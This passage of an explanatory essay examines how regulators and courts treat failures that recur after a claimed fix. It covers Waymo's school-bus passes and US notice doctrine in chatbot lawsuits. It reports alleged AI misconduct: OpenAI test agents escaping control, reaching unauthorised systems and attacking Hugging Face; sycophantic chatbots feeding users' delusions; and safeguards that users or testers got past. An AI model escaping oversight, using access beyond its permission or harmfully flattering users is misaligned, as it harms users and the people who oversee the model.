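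Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September. A video from the same day shows one of its cars in Atlanta stopping and then driving around the front of a school bus, close to children getting off. The video led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week, and NHTSA judged it highly likely that there had been other cases (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

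Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company installed a fix in stages between 5 and 17 November. On 5 November it wrote to the Austin school district in Texas that updates were in place. The district replied on 20 November with *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (Austin ISD, 2025). It had recorded 19 illegal passes of school buses since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo's letter. In one, a student was still in the road. The district told Waymo to keep its cars off the streets for about eight hours each school day until it could guarantee that they would obey the law.

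Those five cases show that Waymo's assurance was premature, but not that the fix failed, since some cars were probably still running the old software. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped driving at those times, whether it had a suitable fix and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

The next case came on 1 December, two weeks after Waymo had updated every car, so an unfinished rollout can't explain it. One of the cars passed a bus whose lights had been flashing for nearly a minute. The district again asked for a pause. According to Community Impact (2025), Waymo refused and disputed the district's assessment of the risk.

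Waymo filed its recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. All of them already had the remedy, so the recall didn't change how they drove. The filing lists 12 citations linked to the defect, the last on 14 November, and doesn't mention the pass on 1 December.

School Transportation News reports that the Austin count had reached 24 by mid-January 2026. Education Week (2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. Another Austin case followed on 25 March. On 6 November NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the fix. The query has not yet produced a finding.

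### One failure or several

Waymo defined the defect by its cause, a car driving on because its software classifies it as blocking another vehicle. NHTSA instead defined the failure by the car's behavior. In its December 2025 letter, the agency asked about every case in which a Waymo passed a bus that was loading, unloading or about to do either, or that had its stop arm out.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal body that investigates transport accidents, describes a case from 12 January 2026. A Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The failure had returned by NHTSA's definition, but by Waymo's the repaired software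 may have worked as intended, since a person made the mistake.

NHTSA's definition is better for judging the repair as a whole, because a child crossing the road faces the same danger whatever the cause. It also fits the early dates better. Waymo says the defect reached most of its cars only in mid-September, so if any of Atlanta's nine violations happened in May, they must have had another cause. The narrower definition is still useful to engineers, who need to know whether their change worked before they look for other causes. In the query, NHTSA plans to examine both whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

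### Did the fix reduce the rate?

Most of the Waymo school bus incidents that NHTSA counted came after the software fix, but the period after the fix was also much longer, so the weekly rate may still have fallen. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA has marked the total as confidential, so outsiders can't compare the rates before and after.

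The Austin district recorded an average of 1.5 passes a week up to 20 November, then five in about five weeks of school, excluding holidays. If nothing had improved, a count of five or fewer would still occur about one time in four, so the early figures hardly show whether the fix helped.

Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has "received no citations since March". If so, its later changes may have worked where the November update did not. But Waymo is cited only if someone records the pass and issues a ticket, and schools were closed for part of that time. A better measure would be how often a car drove past when it encountered a stopped bus. NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of such encounters per car, which would make it possible to calculate that rate.

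### The argument from overall safety

Waymo's main defence is that its cars are safer than human drivers. When it announced the recall, it said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers did, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). It also believed that the November update had made its cars better than people at stopping for school buses. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, pointed out in January that none of the school-bus incidents had involved a collision.

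This is a reasonable argument against taking the cars off the road. The district's demand would have protected children only if the people who replaced the Waymos on those journeys were more likely to obey the law, and they might have passed more buses. Five other vehicles also passed the bus in Austin on 12 January, and the Waymo had been the first to stop.

But the comparison doesn't show whether the repair worked. A car can have an excellent record with pedestrians and still repeat a failure its maker said was fixed. Waymo has restricted its cars in other cases. After some drove into standing water on faster roads, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it developed a permanent remedy. NHTSA accepted this as an interim measure but told the company to file a description of the final remedy. In a recall over closed freeway construction zones, Waymo restricted freeway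 driving, according to NHTSA. For the school buses, it could have rerouted cars around stops at the relevant hours, which would have disrupted its service much less than a citywide pause.

### What is missing for chatbots

The table compares the evidence available to NHTSA with what a regulator would have if a chatbot's failure returned.

| Evidence | Waymo and school buses | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
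| Definition of the failure | NHTSA wrote one that covers every cause | Usually the developer's own wording |
| Compulsory reports | Crashes, even with minor injuries | Only serious incidents, under a few laws |
| List of affected products | Every car, all owned by Waymo | Complete on the developer's servers, missing for downloaded copies |
| Software version | NHTSA can demand it for each incident | Developers have it but seldom publish it |
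| Number of chances to fail | NHTSA asked for it | Developers could estimate it from their logs |
| Independent witness | Cameras on the buses | Often nobody but the user |

Mandatory reporting works quickly after a crash. When a Waymo struck a child in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later. An equally minor injury from a chatbot's advice would probably not have to be reported under current AI laws. But crash reports would not have revealed the school-bus failure either, because no car hit anyone in those incidents. The evidence against Waymo's remedy comes largely from the school district's cameras.

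Few chatbot failures leave that kind of record. If the household chatbot recommends the poisonous mixture in a private conversation, the only witness may be a user who doesn't know the advice is dangerous. The developer could search its logs for such answers, but this raises privacy problems and depends on a classifier that recognises dangerous advice.

But chatbots are much easier to test than cars. A regulator could ask the chatbot hundreds of questions about cleaning products in an afternoon, while NHTSA can't arrange hundreds of encounters with school buses that quickly. With powers like NHTSA's, the regulator could define the failure as recommending any dangerous mixture, and demand the date of every change to the model, its instructions and its filters. It could then run the same questions on the versions from before and after the repair, as NHTSA did with Tesla's warnings. This would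 only work if the developer kept the old version.

The regulator would also have to move faster. NHTSA opened its query 354 days after Waymo finished installing the fix. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about that time, so a regulator working at NHTSA's pace might be testing a repair to a model that the developer had already replaced.

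## How courts treat prior notice

Unlike regulators, who can test a repair while the product is still in use, courts usually examine a failure after someone has been hurt. They ask what the company knew beforehand and whether it responded reasonably. Lawsuits from 2025 and 2026 allege a great deal about what AI developers knew, but the main rulings of early 2026 on injuries linked to ChatGPT were procedural, and the clearest jury verdict on a known risk came in a case about a car.

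### The American rules

Most of these rules come from state law and vary by state. The Restatements, the American Law Institute's summaries of case law, describe the usual versions. Courts often follow the Restatements but don't have to.

- Negligence. A company must take reasonable care. Under section 3 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts on physical and emotional harm, this depends on how likely and how severe the foreseeable harm is, and on the burden of preventing it.
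- Design defect. Section 2 of the Restatement's volume on products liability calls a design defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), California's supreme court also let plaintiffs show that a product was less safe than ordinary consumers expect.
- Failure to warn. The same section calls a product defective if it isn't reasonably safe because it lacks a reasonable warning about a foreseeable risk.
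- Warnings after sale. Section 10 requires a warning if the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk, can identify and reach people who probably don't know about it, and the risk is serious enough to justify the effort.
- Recalls after sale. Section 11 creates no general duty to recall a product. A seller is liable for a careless recall only if the government ordered the recall or the seller chose to carry one out.
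- Similar earlier incidents. Federal judges admit evidence of these if they were "substantially similar" to the one at trial. In *Four Corners Helicopters v. Turbomeca* (1992), an appeals court accepted a looser similarity when the plaintiff only wants to prove notice.
- Punitive damages. California's Civil Code, section 3294, allows these for "malice", which includes a conscious disregard for people's safety. The plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence, and must tie the conduct to an officer, director or managing agent of the company.
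- Later repairs. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 stops a plaintiff from using a repair made after the injury to prove negligence or a defect. The plaintiff may still use it for other purposes, such as showing that a repair was feasible if the company denies this.

Rule 407 gives a developer little protection when a failure recurs. Suppose the household chatbot's recipe poisons one user in March, the developer adds a filter in April, and the recipe poisons a second user in June. The first user can't use the filter to prove fault, because it is a repair made after the injury. But the filter came before the second user's injury, so the rule doesn't apply if that user sues. The jury can hear that the developer knew of the danger and was able to act on it, and can hear exactly what it did.

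California's rule protects developers even less. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's supreme court held that the rule does not apply to strict liability claims, in which a plaintiff has to prove a defect but not carelessness. Even the first user could use the April filter in a California court to argue that the March design was defective.

Sections 10 and 11 suit products that leave the maker's control, such as lawnmowers. The chatbot's developer still runs the product and can message every account holder, so it would struggle to argue that a warning was impractical. Each release after the report is also arguably a new product, subject to the ordinary duties on design and warnings. The two sections matter more for downloaded models, whose developers may not know who has a copy.

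Section 11 could also discourage developers from announcing fixes. If courts applied it to software updates, a developer that announced a fix and carried it out carelessly could face a claim that a silent developer would avoid. But a company that runs the product itself may be negligent even if it stays silent, because it continues to offer a service it knows to be dangerous.

### When two failures are "substantially similar"

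Judges decide similarity case by case, and the answer depends on how broadly they define the failure class. Suppose the June victim asked for the recipe as a limerick and heard it from the kitchen speaker. The victim's lawyer wants the jury to know about three earlier reports:

1. In March, the website gave the same recipe in answer to a plain question.
2. In April, it recommended mixing a different dangerous pair of products.
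3. In May, it described a poisonous mushroom as safe to eat.

If the class is dangerous mixtures, the first two reports are similar. If the class is dangerous household advice, all three reports are similar. If the class is only this recipe on this product, the developer can argue that even the March report is different, because it involved neither verse nor the speaker.

Whether a court admits an earlier report also depends on what it is offered to prove. Under the approach in *Four Corners*, a judge might admit the April report to show that the developer had reason to check other mixtures, but not to prove that the speaker's advice was defective. The mushroom report is weaker evidence for both purposes, since few engineers who learned of it would think to check bathroom cleaners.

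Engineering tests could make these decisions less arbitrary. If a repair for the plain question also stops the limerick, the two failures probably share a cause. If it doesn't, the failures may be different, or the repair may have been too narrow. The developer's announcement is also useful evidence, because a company that publicly said it had fixed "dangerous mixtures" can hardly claim later that it knew about only one pair of products.

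A broad definition of the failure also has a drawback for plaintiffs. They can easily prove that every developer knows chatbots sometimes give dangerous advice, but they will find it very hard to name a reasonable design that would prevent it altogether. They therefore need a definition broad enough to cover the earlier warnings but narrow enough that the failure it describes can be fixed.

### The coordinated ChatGPT cases

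On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy in San Francisco granted a request to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI, which are now known collectively as JCCP 5431. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) paused the cases until a single judge could take them over. OpenAI supported coordination, but the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, and the bank representing Suzanne Adams's estate opposed it.

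The request covered the first eight cases. It alleges that ChatGPT was unreasonably dangerous and that OpenAI released it without reasonable testing and safeguards and failed to warn users. The alleged defects include heightened sycophancy, a memory that stored intimate details, and a human-like manner that fostered dependence. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* counts five cases about deaths, including two deaths of minors, and cautions that the request is one side's account. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) describes some legal theories in one of the eight cases as novel, including a claim that OpenAI deliberately aided or encouraged a suicide.

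These are all allegations. Judge Murphy decided that the cases were complex and suitable for one judge, which is a question of efficiency. He did not find that the failures were substantially similar, so a later trial judge could still exclude one plaintiff's conversations from another's case.

A federal ruling two months later shows that a court may treat the causes of two deaths in one event as separate questions. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions. Adams's estate sued in state court and Soelberg's in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause its case because of the state one. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He reasoned that whether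 GPT-4o caused Adams's death by encouraging delusions was not necessarily the same question as whether it caused Soelberg's suicide that way.

Courthouse News reports that both estates make the same claims, including defective design and failure to warn, but that Seeborg found "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve the federal one. The ruling let the federal case continue but contains no finding about what OpenAI knew or what caused the deaths.

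The strength of the notice evidence in these cases depends heavily on whether the death came before or after OpenAI publicly acknowledged the risk. Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI finished releasing its most sycophantic update to GPT-4o. On 2 May, in its public account of that update, OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. Zane Shamblin, whose parents brought one of the eight cases, died in mid-2025, and Soelberg and his mother died in August. Their families can cite that statement as notice. Raine's parents need earlier evidence, such as internal documents.

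OpenAI can answer that it had withdrawn the faulty update by then. The later plaintiffs would have to show that the restored model still had the failure. OpenAI's own tests help them, since GPT-4o was more than twice as sycophantic as GPT-5. This result supports the claim that a better design was possible, though it can't show that sycophancy caused a particular death.

Whether a jury hears about GPT-5 may depend on the court. OpenAI released the model within days of the two deaths in the Adams family, so it may count as a later repair. Both estates are suing over the same chatbot conversations. Soelberg's estate is suing in federal court, where Rule 407 would normally bar using such a repair to prove a defect. Adams's estate is suing in a California court, where *Ault* would allow that use in a strict liability claim.

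### A warning about one user

In another California case, the alleged notice concerned a person. A woman who is suing anonymously says that ChatGPT fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him produce false clinical reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) describes two accounts of when OpenAI knew:

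- The woman says that an automated system flagged the man's account in August 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and deactivated it. An employee reviewed it the next day and restored it, although the chat logs named people he was targeting. OpenAI also failed to act, she says, after she submitted a notice of abuse.
- OpenAI says that it suspended the account on 8 April 2026, when it first learned of the situation. She sued the following day.

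On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until 6 May, when the court would consider a longer order, and to give the man's chat logs to her lawyers. The order was an emergency measure, so it doesn't establish that OpenAI had ignored earlier warnings. It also required little of the company, which had already suspended the account.

The August review could matter more than the order. The law generally treats a company as knowing what employees learn in the course of their work, so if the allegation is true, OpenAI probably had notice for negligence purposes eight months before it says it did. That notice might not be enough for punitive damages, because a safety reviewer is unlikely to be an officer, director or managing agent. It is unclear whether an automated flag that no person had read would count as the company's knowledge.

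To assess notice here, a jury would decide whether OpenAI knew that this user was threatening people, and would not need to define a class of failures. Reports about a model's behaviour are rarely this specific.

### What the states say OpenAI knew

State governments have sued mainly under consumer-protection and public-nuisance laws. A state can usually win a consumer-protection case by showing that a company misled people, without proving that the product caused a particular death. Evidence of what the company knew still helps show that its reassuring statements were deceptive.

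Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe and reliable "despite knowing the danger". Much of the complaint's evidence was public, including academic studies, news stories and injured families' lawsuits. Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman over allegations of marketing ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the attorney general also accused the company, at a news conference, of suppressing internal safety warnings. Internal warnings would be stronger evidence than press coverage, because they could show what particular people at OpenAI knew and when.

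A federal privacy rule applies when an online service has actual knowledge that it is collecting data from a child under 13. The Florida complaint stretches the idea of notice by arguing that "widespread reporting" about children's use of ChatGPT gives OpenAI this knowledge. Such reporting is good evidence that OpenAI should have known many children were using the product, but weaker evidence that it knew a particular account belonged to a child.

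Texas sued OpenAI on 23 October, also naming Altman personally. According to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026), the suit alleges that OpenAI failed to warn of ChatGPT's dangers, and it cites several of the same deaths as Florida's. Some of the wording is almost identical, including the claim that a "web of deceit" was behind OpenAI's growth, so the Texas suit adds little independent evidence. Klibanoff (2026) reports in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that Elon Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI, was funding the attorney general's campaign for the US Senate. That is a reason to examine the allegations carefully, though it doesn't make them false.

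Texas wants a court-approved outside evaluator to review each new model before its release in the state. If a court agreed, the requirement would go further than most existing AI rules because someone other than the developer would check whether known failures had returned.

Nine days before Texas sued OpenAI, eight other states filed separate suits against it: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the eight suits share lawyers and large identical passages. The states rely on whistleblowers and other insiders who indicated that OpenAI should have known of the dangers, and on the company's admissions about its agents' attack on Hugging Face. They also point to safeguards that users can easily get around. Because the complaints overlap so much, they are closer to one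 set of allegations than to eight separate investigations, although the courts could reach different conclusions.

California's suit, filed on 16 November, comes closest to alleging a failed repair. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. OpenAI has partly accepted this criticism. Attorney General Rob Bonta wrote in a newsletter that the company "disregarded red flags", as quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

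The California complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint's opening summary doesn't give the dates of these incidents. Any that occurred before July would show that OpenAI had notice before the Hugging Face attack, while any that occurred after its August repairs would suggest that those repairs had failed. Some might also be minor events in which a safeguard caught the agent quickly. Bonta's office says that OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all of them, so the lawsuit may be most useful for its power to compel documents.

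### Warnings from company leaders as evidence

Four days before California sued, a group of nonprofits filed a much more far-reaching suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies, seeking an injunction under the state's unfair-competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) uses the companies' own warnings to argue that they know their technology is dangerous and can't control it. It quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" and Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon", and cites Dario Amodei's estimate of about a 25% chance that the future of AI will go very badly.

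These statements make it hard for the companies to say the possibility of catastrophe never occurred to them, but they are much less useful for showing notice of a specific failure. A remark from 2015 doesn't identify a product, a defect or a precaution that the company should have taken. Some of the quotations are predictions about systems that did not yet exist.

The 2026 incidents are better evidence for the nonprofits. Their complaint describes the July escape and later cases in which agents reached systems they had no permission to enter. A company that saw one such escape had reason to look for others, regardless of its chief executive's past statements about the end of the world. But incidents at one company don't automatically give the other four notice of a flaw in their own systems. The nonprofits would need to show that all five companies' systems shared the flaw and that the other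 four knew or should have known this.

### OpenAI's defences

In the Raine case, OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused the harm. It argued that Adam had shown serious risk factors for years before he used the product. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's claim that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Causation is a separate question from notice, so a company that knew everything about the failure can still win on causation.

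The 100 messages help both sides. They suggest that a safeguard worked repeatedly, but also that the system detected signs of danger more than 100 times and let the conversations continue. The family says that ChatGPT helped Adam plan his death. A repair that adds a helpline number to an otherwise harmful conversation may improve a test score without protecting the user.

OpenAI also denies that it knew of the particular danger. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company responded to a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University by arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned, and that it had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack.

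This defence is stronger against the claim that OpenAI should have called the police, where it matters a great deal whether anyone there knew about this man, than against the claim that ChatGPT should have stopped answering. OpenAI didn't need to know who he was for ChatGPT to stop. Florida says that ChatGPT told him what makes a shooting attract national attention and, minutes before the attack, explained how to operate his gun. For the second claim, the relevant question would be whether OpenAI knew that its product answered such sequences of questions.

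American courts seldom require one person to protect another from a third party's crime. A well-known exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), which requires therapists to take reasonable steps to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. A chatbot's developer has far more users than a therapist has patients and knows much less about most of them, so a duty to investigate every alarming conversation would be hard to meet. The argument for a duty is stronger when an employee has reviewed an account and seen the names of intended victims, as the woman in the stalking case alleges happened.

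Another possible defence is free speech. The best-known early ruling on it involved a different company, Character.AI, which makes chatbots with invented personalities. In a lawsuit over the suicide of Sewell Setzer, a Florida teenager, the company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output. The Star's *In lawsuit over teen's death, US judge rejects arguments* (2025) reports that a federal judge rejected the argument in May 2025 "at least for now" and let the case proceed. Futurism quotes the judge, Anne Conway, explaining that the defendants had failed to say "why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

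Conway's decision came at an early stage, and the parties later agreed to settle, so it binds no other court. If another judge treated a chatbot's answers as protected speech, proof of notice would help plaintiffs much less, because a publisher isn't normally liable just for knowing that some readers might act on a dangerous idea.

OpenAI responded to the eight states by saying it had already added parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections. Its statement, quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), also said that "no system can be perfect". A reasonable court would not demand perfection, but a list of safeguards doesn't show how often the known failures still occur.

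### Complaints about false statements

In defamation law, notice matters because it affects what the defendant knew. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public official must show that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, and later cases extended this requirement to public figures. A developer seldom knows in advance that its model will invent a story about someone. Once that person complains, the developer knows what the false statement is, whom it concerns and why it is false.

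*Walters v. OpenAI* involved no prior complaint about the false statement. In 2023, ChatGPT told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist soon found that this was false and didn't publish it. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. The court pointed to ChatGPT's warnings that it could be wrong, and found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent or had known that this statement was false. OpenAI's general knowledge that the model makes mistakes was not enough to show that it knew about this one. Walters had also never asked for a correction, which ruled out punitive damages under Georgia law.

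In *Starbuck v. Meta*, filed in April 2025, the activist Robby Starbuck alleged that Meta's chatbot had falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol. By his account, he told Meta in August 2024 and the company blocked some written answers about him, but its voice assistant repeated the accusation months later. If so, Meta's fix did not cover the voice assistant. Meta settled in August 2025, so no court decided whether his earlier notice had given the company the knowledge required for liability.

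Starbuck sued Google that October over different false claims, some from its Bard chatbot in 2023 and others from a later model called Gemma. He said he had repeatedly notified the company. Google replied that most of the claims concerned Bard errors it had worked to address in 2023. The dispute again depends on how broadly the failure class is defined. If each invented story is a separate failure, a new story from Gemma is a new failure, but if the failure was a tendency to invent crimes about Starbuck, Google had notice of it long before Gemma's answers.

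Defamation is in some ways an easy case for a notice rule, because a complaint names one person and the developer can test a repair by asking hundreds of questions about that person. A report that a chatbot encourages delusions also establishes when the developer knew of the problem, but it covers millions of possible conversations, so it is less clear what the developer has to correct.

### A jury verdict on a known risk

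*Benavides v. Tesla* is useful because a jury decided it. In April 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot drove through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car after the driver looked down for his phone. The crash killed Naibel Benavides and seriously injured her boyfriend.

The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had known for years that drivers using Autopilot stopped paying attention and used it on unsuitable roads. After a fatal crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board had recommended that Tesla and other carmakers limit such systems to the roads they were designed for and monitor drivers better. Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom ruled that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had recklessly disregarded human life.

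On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and the driver 67%. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

How similar the 2016 and 2019 crashes are depends on how a judge defines the failure. The first car hit a lorry crossing a highway, and the second ran through the end of a road. A judge who defined the failure as "not detecting a crossing lorry" would have seen little connection. The crashes are much more alike under the safety board's description in its recommendations, which was an inattentive driver using Autopilot on a road it wasn't designed for. A clear warning from an outside expert can therefore help define the class of failure before anyone sues.

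The jury held Tesla partly responsible even though the driver had made an obvious mistake. AI developers that blame users for misusing a chatbot may also be held partly responsible if the misuse was well known. However, the verdict doesn't show which evidence persuaded the jurors, and Tesla's marketing was also at issue. It also doesn't show whether Tesla's December 2023 recall worked, because the crash happened more than four years before the recall.

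### A request for permanent safeguards in Grok

A damages award leaves the company to decide what to change, but a claimant can also ask the court to order specific changes. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, sued in London in June 2026 over sexualised images and a video that users had made of her with Grok. She alleges misuse of private information and breaches of data-protection law. In July she asked for an order requiring "effective and permanent technical measures" to stop Grok from making manipulated images of her.

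Earlier failures matter because an English court will not normally grant an injunction unless there is a real risk that the wrong will happen again. xAI's January restrictions, and the tests that later got past them, are evidence of that risk. But xAI can argue that it has since strengthened its safeguards and that an order is unnecessary.

The word "permanent" is difficult for engineers because no developer can guarantee that a repair will never fail. But Asato's request concerns only one person. xAI could compare each uploaded photograph and each finished image with pictures of her, and retest with every new release. This would require xAI to process images of her face, and it wouldn't protect people who can't afford to sue.

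The House of Lords held in *Redland Bricks v. Morris* (1970) that a defendant ordered to act must know exactly what it has to do. An order for "effective" measures might not meet that standard, because xAI and Asato could disagree about whether one image in a million attempts was a breach. A judge could instead require named safeguards on every Grok product, with independent tests at fixed intervals. That order would be easier to enforce, but xAI could comply with it even if Grok still produced an occasional image.

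### Whether the use of notice discourages testing

If a developer's records can prove that it knew about a failure, the developer has a reason not to look for failures or write them down. American law reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it.

In an ordinary negligence case, a developer gains little by staying ignorant, because the court also considers what the developer should have known. Researchers, journalists and users report many failures anyway. Under strict liability, the developer may have to pay for a defect it never discovered.

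Prior notice matters for punitive damages because they usually require proof that the company consciously disregarded a danger. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 limits the use of later repairs to prove fault, but in *Prentiss & Carlisle v. Koehring-Waterous* (1992), a federal appeals court held that the rule does not protect a company's investigation of what went wrong. A jury may therefore see a developer's list of discovered failures even when evidence of its later fixes is excluded.

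Punitive damages can discourage a developer from looking for failures when its repairs are only partly effective. Suppose an undiscovered failure would injure ten people and the developer would owe each of them $1 million, or $10 million in total. If the developer finds the failure and its repair prevents eight of the injuries, it owes $2 million. Even if a jury adds punitive damages of three times that amount, the total is $8 million, which is less than the developer would have owed without testing. If the repair prevents only five injuries, the total is $20 million, and the developer would have been better off financially not testing.

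The problem disappears if juries award punitive damages only against developers that ignored what they found. The developer with the weaker repair would then owe $5 million, half the cost of not testing. The legal standard already supports this limit, since a company that investigates a danger and seriously tries to repair it is not consciously disregarding it. But a developer can't be sure that a jury will see its attempt as serious, especially if the failure returned.

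An AI developer that searches thoroughly for jailbreaks may record thousands, while one that barely looks may record ten. Jurors could easily take the longer list as evidence of a more dangerous product. The state lawsuits already quote OpenAI's own admissions about its escaped agents, which gives its lawyers an obvious reason to recommend that it disclose less about future incidents.

Keeping all safety tests secret in court would go too far, because it would also protect a company that found a serious failure and did nothing for a year. Federal Rule of Evidence 403 is more limited and lets a judge exclude evidence when the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its probative value. A judge could exclude the total number of logged failures but admit the entries about the failure at issue, including the dates on which the developer discovered, repaired and retested it. A careful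 developer would want the jury to see those entries because they would show that it had acted on the failure.
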